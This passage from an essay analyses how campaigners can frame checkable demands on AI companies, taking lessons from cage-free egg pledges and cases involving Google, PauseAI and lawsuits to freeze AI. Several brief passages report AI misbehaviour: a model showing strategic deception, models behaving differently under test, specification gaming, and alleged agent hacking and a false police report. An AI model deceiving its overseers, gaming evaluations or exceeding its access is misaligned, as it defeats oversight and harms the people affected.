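When the campaign is wrong, it should correct the page within a day, change the verdict if the error affects it, keep the old wording readable, and tell every journalist who received the first version. If the company published on time but not in the place the demand named, it seems petty to call that a failure. The campaign can record "met" and ask the company to move the document.

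### When to grant an extension

Sometimes a company has a good reason for needing more time. A campaign can agree to an extension if the company does four things:

1. It asks before the due date.
2. It gives a reason that outsiders can check.
3. It names a new calendar date.
4. It publishes evidence of the work finished so far.

Suppose a report is due on 30 June, and Google writes on 10 June that it will be three weeks late because two of its assessor's staff are ill. The assessor confirms this, Google posts a new date of 21 July, and the assessor publishes its verdicts on the controls it has already tested. The campaign should agree to the extension, and if the report arrives by the new date, the campaign can record "met, extended from 30 June". If Google first mentions the illness on 2 July, the report is late. If Google's only explanation in June is that it wants "to get this right",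 the campaign should refuse, because nobody can check that reason.

Egg companies blamed shortages for their delays, and outsiders could check that claim against the survey of US producers. Bird flu was a real problem, but advocates told Faunalytics that there had been earlier outbreaks and that companies had had years to prepare. A campaign can reasonably reject a reason for delay that the company knew about when it made the pledge.

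It also helps to know how long other companies took. Leading US restaurants and convenience stores needed an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges, according to Humane League data that Faunalytics reports, and most companies had given themselves about a decade. A company that asks for an eleventh year should therefore explain why it needs one. But Faunalytics says many of these deadlines came from campaign pressure or a popular benchmark year rather than a realistic plan, so a campaign that chose the date itself should be more willing to extend it once.

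A demand that falls due on the day of a model's release shouldn't need extensions, because the company chooses the day.

### What a fulfilment rate counts

A campaign that makes the same demand of several companies will want to announce an overall score. That score depends heavily on which pledges or companies are in the denominator. Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* gives two figures from the same Open Wing Alliance report. Companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by 2024, and 82% of global companies with global pledges were making good progress. The two figures are not interchangeable, because the second covers a different group and uses a looser test.

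After Carley Betts shared the 92% figure on an online forum, commenters asked what share of hens or eggs the successful companies handled, and what share of pledges were met on time. The 92% would overstate progress if companies with more hens kept fewer pledges. The alliance had counted pledges due by 2023 in April 2024, and pledges due by 2024 in July 2025, so the second group had three extra months to finish. Betts said that work on an egg investigation had delayed the report, and that the rate would have risen even with data from April 2025. This supports the upward trend but doesn't give an on-time rate.

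Faunalytics has figures that allow a rough count by hens in the United States. One researcher estimated that 75% of US hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges. The share had risen from 6% in 2015 to 46%. Measured from that starting point, the country had come 58% of the way:

(46 − 6) ÷ (75 − 6) = 0.58

Some of that rise came from state laws, so the pledges can't take credit for all of it.

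For AI companies, a comparable weight might be the number of users. In an invented example, five companies promised to post safety test results by the day they released their next model.

| Company | Users (millions) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Broken |
| B | 250 | Met |
| C | 100 | Late |
| D | 40 | Met |
| E | 10 | Withdrawn |

The campaign could announce any of these rates:

- kept on time, counting companies: 2 of 5 = 40%
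- kept on time or late: 3 of 5 = 60%
- the same, leaving out the company that withdrew: 3 of 4 = 75%
- kept on time, weighted by users: (250 + 40) ÷ 1,000 = 29%

Each way of calculating the score is arithmetically correct, so the campaign has to choose its method before it knows the results. It should keep withdrawn pledges in the denominator, or a company could improve the industry's score by abandoning its promise.

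Weighting by users can let one large company decide the result. If A had met the demand and B had broken it, the simple count would still be 40%, but the weighted rate would rise to 64%. User numbers make sense as weights when the harm is a chatbot giving dangerous advice to the public, but less so when it is model theft, because a company with few users may still have the model that thieves most want to steal. The safest approach is to publish the whole list of verdicts with the simple count, and to add a weighted rate only if the campaign announced the weights in advance.

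### Reward and pressure

Other companies will watch how the campaign treats the one it has judged. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warns that attacks on partial progress teach companies to disclose less. He compares this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. He adds that attacks on executives' frank warnings also draw legislators' attention to the companies that speak openly and away from those that keep quiet.

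Johnston suggested "a careful balance of carrots and sticks", though he said he wasn't sure about it. His example was a press release in which Mercy For Animals commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a pledge on chicken welfare. He assumed its writer didn't think Popeyes had stopped abusing animals. The release showed Popeyes and its competitors that companies would be praised for moving ahead of the rest and pressured for lagging.

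One reader replied that, from the campaigners' point of view, AI companies had already behaved badly by building models they believed might kill everyone, and the public ought to know. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but he thought a campaign should cooperate whenever a company did something for safety and punish it only when it didn't.

Another reader argued that belligerent activists help moderate ones, so one group could attack the companies while another praised them. This reader also saw almost no risk that the heads of AI companies would stop talking. Johnston answered that extreme action on an issue may well help moderates, but attacking a particular small reform probably doesn't help that reform. He guessed the nearest parallel was PETA calling cage-free eggs a scam. In his experience, such claims only strengthened the myth that the change was meaningless, although evidence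 showed that it nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering. The reader was persuaded and withdrew the objection.

All this rests on Johnston's experience rather than a study. The reader was probably right that executives would keep talking, since Amodei was still writing publicly about loss of control in late 2026. The risk to documents seems greater, because a company can leave a page out of a safety report without anyone noticing.

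The Open Wing Alliance rewards and pressures companies in one publication. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) sorts companies into "Early Birds", which are honouring their promises, and "Bad Eggs", which aren't. An AI campaign could sort companies by its verdicts in the same way, which would place a company that had partly met a demand above one that had ignored it.

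### Whether Google was the right target

PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro faced a version of Johnston's problem. In an online discussion of the parliamentarians' letter, one critic said Google ranked third or better among AI companies in publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI. The critic also doubted that Google had broken its promise, and thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on because most of the risk comes from models companies use internally.

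Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was close by. DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A defender of the letter said that DeepMind was the only leading AI developer based in the UK, which mattered because UK politicians had signed the letter. The defender also said that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations for safety, while most people didn't know that Google had fallen short. Someone else suggested that Google deserved more scrutiny because its models were further ahead.

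After seeing the details, including that the UK AI Security Institute had no access before release, the critic accepted that Google hadn't fully complied. The critic still didn't care much about these particular commitments, and preferred a deadline of a month after release, fearing that a same-day deadline would rush the tests and distract safety staff. The defender replied that the real complaint was about testing, because Google had promised to assess the model before releasing it.

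Google seems a reasonable choice of target. UK legislators have more influence over a company with a London headquarters than over xAI, and a company with a good reputation has more to lose. But targeting one of the better performers can teach the others that signing commitments only brings trouble. PauseAI could have reduced that risk by publishing a short comparison showing Google ahead of Meta and xAI. Instead, TIME pointed out xAI's and OpenAI's lapses.

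### What changed at Google

PauseAI made the same three demands at its protest on 30 June 2025 and in the letter of 29 August. None had a due date, so this table uses an invented one, 31 December 2025.

| Demand | What Google had done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Define "deployment" | Tied its risk assessments to a model's "first external deployment", apparently without saying whether an experimental launch counts | Not met |
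| Publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models | Published the Gemini 3 Pro report alongside the model, but apparently no specific timeline for later ones | Not met, though its practice improved |
| Name the testers of each model and the dates of their tests | Named three testers of Gemini 3 in a blog post, without dates | Partly met |

The Gemini 3 Pro report was a clear improvement on the 22-day wait for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testing in each area of risk, including a set of about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism. It also includes an awkward finding, that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". But it identifies the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", and they tested a similar earlier version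 of the model, not the one Google released.

A reader commenting on the review of the report in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter welcomed the better timing but couldn't see why Google kept the testers anonymous. The reader pointed out that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in a post about its partnership with the UK institute that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which the safety report hadn't named, had helped to test its models, including Gemini 3.

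It is hard to say how much of this PauseAI caused. The strongest example of its influence is Google's answer to TIME about government testing, which came as the letter was released. PauseAI's own account, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, singles out that answer. TIME might have got the same answer without the letter, but the letter gave it a reason to ask.

The protest alone doesn't seem to have changed Google's model cards quickly. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) still referred to "third party external testers" without naming them.

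The case that the campaign led to the on-time Gemini 3 Pro report is weaker, because Google had other reasons to publish it. Journalists had criticised the company since April, well before the protest, and Google said that month that a card would come with the full launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. California's law requiring a report with each new frontier model was also due to take effect within weeks of the Gemini 3 Pro release. Any of these reasons could have been enough, and the campaign may have added to them.

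Later documents don't suggest steady progress. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called the next model's card "thin". The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google nearly as much discretion as the Seoul commitments did. If PauseAI returns to Google, it could first save a copy of the current report, then ask for the testers' names and dates to appear in the safety report itself by the day of release.

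## Safety goals that resist this kind of demand

PauseAI asked Google for a definition, a timeline and some names. Google could supply them all without making Gemini any safer, and many people who worry about AI care more about whether anyone can control the next model. Campaigners often raise five goals of this harder kind:

- A model's aims match what its makers intended.
- Safety staff can overrule commercial pressure.
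- A company's security would stop a state attacker.
- A company would really stop if danger appeared.
- Companies do not race each other.

### Five attempts

A campaign worried about a model's aims might start with this:

> By 30 June 2027 the company will show that its most capable model shares its makers' aims.

The sentence has an actor and a date, but nobody could say what evidence would satisfy it, because researchers have no agreed measure of what a model is trying to do. Eight US states have the same problem in lawsuits filed in October 2026, which ask courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A judge who agreed would have to decide whose values count and how sure OpenAI has to be.

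The drafter could instead use an existing test and demand that the model lie less than 5% of the time on MASK, the honesty test that xAI chose. Outsiders could check that, but a model can pass a test without having the property the test is meant to detect. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model might behave better under test without anyone at the company intending it.

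For safety staff, the obvious demand is a formal veto:

> By 30 June 2027 the company will give its head of safety the power to block any release, and will publish the rule.

This would improve on current practice. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. But a head of safety whom the chief executive can replace may never use the veto. If two years pass without a blocked release, outsiders can't tell whether every model was safe or nobody dared to object. Demanding at least one blocked release a year wouldn't help. As with the honesty test, the company could comply without having an effective veto, by blocking a release it didn't care about.

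Security against a foreign government fails for another reason:

> By 30 June 2027 an outside team will try to steal the model's weights, using the methods of a state intelligence agency, and will publish what happened.

The evidence has to stay secret, because a detailed account of a successful theft would help other thieves. The team could publish only whether the defences held, but a hired team doesn't have an intelligence agency's years of patience or its ability to threaten employees. A real agency would be very unlikely to reveal its best methods in an exercise. A published result that the defences held would therefore show only that the company had kept out a good hired team. The low scores for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study are partly due to missing documents, but no document could show whether a company would withstand an attack by a state.

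The demand to stop looks simpler:

> If one of its models becomes dangerous, the company will stop training it.

Even if this promise had a well-defined trigger in place of "becomes dangerous", outsiders could see that the company had made it but not whether the company would keep it when a rival was a month ahead. Several companies have already weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

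A campaign could ask for a drill in which the head of safety orders a 48-hour halt to a large training run and the company publishes the date and what went wrong. The drill would usefully show whether the company is able to stop a run, but not whether it would be willing to stop one outside a drill.

The last goal is about several companies at once:

> The company will not release a model sooner than it would have done without competitors.

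Nobody knows when that would have been. The drafter could demand at least six months between major releases, which one company can do and outsiders can check. But if its rivals carry on, they will still be racing each other.

A joint slowdown would fix this, but it carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs say that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging cooperation and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone. But if public statements can amount to an agreement, a company might also take a risk by publicly offering to delay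 a release provided two named rivals do the same. Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help for the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

The five attempts fail for five separate causes, and each would need a different remedy:

| Cause | Goals it blocks | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure exists | Aims | A measure that reliably predicts how models behave in real use |
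| The test can be passed without the property | Aims, safety staff | Evidence from real use and real decisions |
| The evidence must stay secret | Security | An inspector who can see the secrets and whom the public trusts |
| The promise concerns a future choice | Stopping | A penalty that makes carrying on more expensive than stopping |
| The result depends on rivals | Racing | A rule that binds all of them |

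### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A proxy that works today may stop working because a campaign demands it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

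Before anyone asked for safety reports, publishing a long one was some evidence that a company took safety seriously, since a careless company wouldn't have bothered. Now campaigners, groups that score companies on safety, and California's legislators ask for these reports, so careless companies have a reason to publish them too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

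Readers can still learn from what a framework contains or leaves out, but they can't infer that a company is careful just because it published one.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. They give the example of a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

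They also derived a stronger result. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract can be a flat wage, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Any bonus for the measured task would lead the worker to neglect the essential one.

An invented safety team of ten people shows how this might apply to AI. Some of them run tests whose results the company publishes (*m*), and the rest do work that no outsider sees, such as looking for dangers that the tests miss (*u*). Suppose the benefit to safety is √(*m* × *u*), so that it falls to zero if the company neglects either kind of work:

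- before the campaign, five people on each: √(5 × 5) = 5
- after a demand for more published tests, with three people moved across: √(8 × 2) = 4
- after the same demand, with three new people hired: √(8 × 5) ≈ 6.3

The company would publish the same reports in the last two cases, but safety gets worse in one and better in the other. A campaign could try to tell them apart by asking how many people work on safety, but the company might then relabel some engineers as safety staff, another example of Goodhart's law.

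Holmström and Milgrom's model doesn't fit perfectly, because a campaign applies pressure and doesn't pay wages, and a company can hire more staff, whereas a teacher can't add hours to the day. Published and unpublished work can also support each other. A company that has to publish a test must first run it, and may find something that its staff then investigate. In the model, a bonus for one task can increase effort on another if the two tasks support each other. The danger is greatest when a demand calls for a lot of writing and little new investigation.

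### The lawsuit to freeze AI

Some campaigners demand what they want even if they can't say how anyone would measure it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze the development of more advanced AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law.

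According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI carry out or direct research into stronger models on its own.

This demand is well built in some ways. It names the companies, and each could comply on its own by stopping. The baseline is the filing date, so no company can raise its limit by rushing out a stronger model first.

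The demand is weaker on measurement, because "more capable" can depend on how evaluators score a test, as METR's conflicting figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The baseline may also be a model that only a company's staff have used. A court can deal with some of this, since it can order the companies to hand over records and appoint an expert to interpret them. So a judge might be able to check a freeze that campaigners and journalists couldn't.

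It is harder to say when the freeze would end. EconoTimes reports a starting point but no condition for lifting the order. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable Education Fund wants a freeze until "the technology is under control" and Americans have a say in its future, according to a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Common Dreams describes the aim as a halt until guardrails are in place. A company might be able to put guardrails in place, but nobody has said how it would prove that it had the technology under control or that the public had had its say.

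Plaintiffs in two other sets of lawsuits against OpenAI do state a condition. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times.

| Who sued | What they want to stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | New OpenAI models | When OpenAI has outside oversight |
| Eight states | Self-improving OpenAI models | When OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
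| Four advocacy groups | Anything more capable than each company's best model on 12 November 2026 | Not stated |

Florida's condition is the easiest to make checkable, because a court could name the overseer and list what it may inspect. The advocacy groups could similarly ask for the freeze to end when, say, three court-appointed experts had each found that a company could reliably shut down its own agents.

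The groups have reasons not to wait for a better test. They say that AI agents have already hacked private companies, entered government databases without permission and filed a false police report. They also rely on the executives' own warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If he is even roughly right, it would be strange to wait for researchers to agree on a measure. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, wants the court to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

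The plaintiffs also argue that no other industry gets to treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. They say the companies have "no reliable method to control" their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If they are right, demanding better paperwork would not solve the problem. The missing end condition is also defensible, because companies that wanted to end an open-ended freeze would have to propose a test and persuade the judge that it was good enough. Critics now have to prove that a model is dangerous.

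That defence has a weakness in court, because American judges generally want an injunction to make clear what it forbids, and the companies could argue that "more capable" is too vague to do so. The order also wouldn't bind other developers, including those in China, and the Trump administration has resisted broad regulation for fear of losing ground to China. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Florida's request by calling for rules that cover the whole industry and "not just one company", which is a fair point, though it also suits OpenAI.

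No court had ruled on the groups' claims by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A lawsuit can also have effects its plaintiffs didn't ask for. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, calls the existential claims speculative but thinks that, whatever the outcome, the case strengthens the argument for mandatory independent audits, which are much closer to something outsiders can check.

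### Team Human

Team Human is a campaign fronted by online video makers, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, who together have more than 300 million subscribers. It demands "one thing", to slow down AI, and its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

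No company could meet this demand, and the campaign doesn't claim that one could. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* argues that any company that slows down loses ground in the race, so the United States, China and other major countries have to agree to slow down together. It adds that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked governments to make this possible. On this view, demanding restraint from Google alone wastes effort, because Google can't bring about a joint slowdown.

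The campaign also wants nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. It doesn't say which scientists must agree, or how many. The public's agreement is just as hard to establish. The campaign cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but it doesn't say whether a later poll with 51% in favour of going ahead would count as agreement.

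This matters less for a petition than it would for a demand on a company. Team Human's theory is that governments won't act until they see how many people care, and a short, broad statement collects more signatures than a precise one. Its own examples suggest the precision can come later. The Montreal Protocol, which it credits with saving the ozone layer, listed particular chemicals, froze their use at 1986 levels and set dates for cuts. Diplomats wrote those details, while the public's role was to make ministers want a treaty.

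A politician can satisfy a vague petition with a vague response. For example, a minister could set up a working group on AI and say that the government is helping to slow things down. Team Human's page already has a better request, to track and guard the specialised chips used to train AI. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects, and campaigners could ask a named legislator to propose a register of them by a named date.

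### What to ask for instead

When a campaign can't turn a goal into a checkable demand, it has at least four substitutes, and the best one depends on the cause of the difficulty.

**A proxy with an expiry date.** This suits goals without an agreed measure. The campaign demands a particular test and says at the outset when it will stop treating the result as good evidence:

> We will count this test as evidence about the company's models until 31 December 2027. After that we will ask for a different one.

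The expiry date limits the damage from Goodhart's law, because the company has less time to tailor its models to the test. It also stops the company from citing a 2027 result in 2030. The company will know the date from the start, which weakens any complaint that the campaign is moving the goalposts. A year is probably the longest sensible period, given how quickly new models appear. But somebody has to find a new test each year, and results from different tests are hard to compare.

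**A safety case judged by a named panel.** A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. OpenAI called for safety cases for AI in September 2026, so it would have trouble describing a request for one as unreasonable. A demand might read:

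> OpenAI will announce the names of a five-person panel by 1 March 2027. By the day it releases a new general-purpose model, it will publish its safety case and the panel's answers. Each member will answer "convinced", "not convinced" or "couldn't tell", and give reasons.

Outsiders can check this without an agreed measure of safety, because they only have to see whether the case and the five answers are there. The panel can weigh many kinds of evidence, including confidential material that the public can't read. To avoid a fight over who sits on it, OpenAI and the campaign could each choose two members, and those four could choose the fifth.

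A safety case can still be bad. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe. AI companies are tempted to make the same assumption, since they write the safety argument while they want to launch. The panel should therefore include at least one person whose job is to attack the argument. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an outsider can do this.

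The panel in this draft can't stop a release. A campaign could add a demand that OpenAI not launch unless four of the panel's five members are convinced. That would be closer to the goal but much harder to win, and it would again depend on a future choice.

**A duty to explain decisions** suits the goals about safety staff and stopping, where the important events happen in private meetings. Within 14 days of each release, the company would publish who approved it, whether the safety team recommended approval, and whether anyone overruled the team. The company could keep the explanation bland, but to hide a disagreement it would have to write something false, and the employees who were in the room would know. The explanation wouldn't show whether staff felt free to object. A campaign can partly address this by asking that the head of safety personally sign the explanation and be free to publish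 a dissent.

When a safety goal depends on what rivals do, the best request to a company may be to support a rule that binds all of them. A campaign can ask the company to send Congress a signed letter supporting a named bill by a certain date, and to publish everything its lobbyists submit about that bill. Asking it to "support regulation" is too vague. The Future of Life Institute already recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their safety statements. This route also seems safer under competition law, since the users who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for AI regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

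A company's letter can't pass a bill, so the campaign also needs demands on legislators. These can be just as precise, with a bill number, a committee and a vote that anybody can look up. A law could also impose a penalty, which voluntary promises to stop lack. But a law needs equally careful wording. If it required companies to keep AI "under control", a judge would have to decide what that meant, which the drafter had been unable to do.

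These substitutes help least with security against a state. A government agency could inspect the company and publish a one-sentence verdict, but the public would have to trust the agency, which may have its own reasons for calling a national champion secure.

### Leverage against distraction

Some campaigners will conclude that they should make only checkable demands. A campaign that wants AI to be "under control" can't say when it would be satisfied, so a company gains little by giving in. Campaigners also learn what works from checkable demands, because they find out whether they won. A group that has made Google name its testers can point to that result when it approaches the next company.

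Other campaigners will argue that small demands crowd out the ones that matter. Journalists and supporters have limited attention, and a company that meets five demands about documents can announce that it has satisfied its critics while it builds something it can't control. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has little reason to celebrate a better model card. Asking for so little may also suggest that the rest of what the company does is acceptable.

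The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Leading companies published fuller safety frameworks while weakening their promises to pause. This fits crowding out, but competition alone could have caused the retreat. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, no company scored above C- for preventing existential catastrophe. This suggests that better documents haven't brought the larger goal much closer, although the companies might have done even worse without them.

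The animal campaigns offer some evidence for each side. The cage-free demand was narrow, it changed the way many companies buy eggs, and the same groups later asked for more. But their success with eggs didn't carry over to the chicken pledge, so winning a small demand doesn't seem to make a much larger one easy.

The value of a small demand depends largely on whether it adds to a company's safety work or only moves it around, as in the example of the ten-person team. A demand that makes a company run a new test or let in an outsider it had kept out probably adds something, but a demand for another document about existing work probably doesn't. A campaign with few staff should drop that last kind first.

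A campaign can make both kinds of demand if it keeps them apart. It can state the large goal in plain words, admit that nobody can yet measure it, and list its checkable demands separately. It should also say in advance that meeting all the checkable demands wouldn't show that a company's models are safe. Otherwise, a company that meets them is likely to present that as proof of safety.
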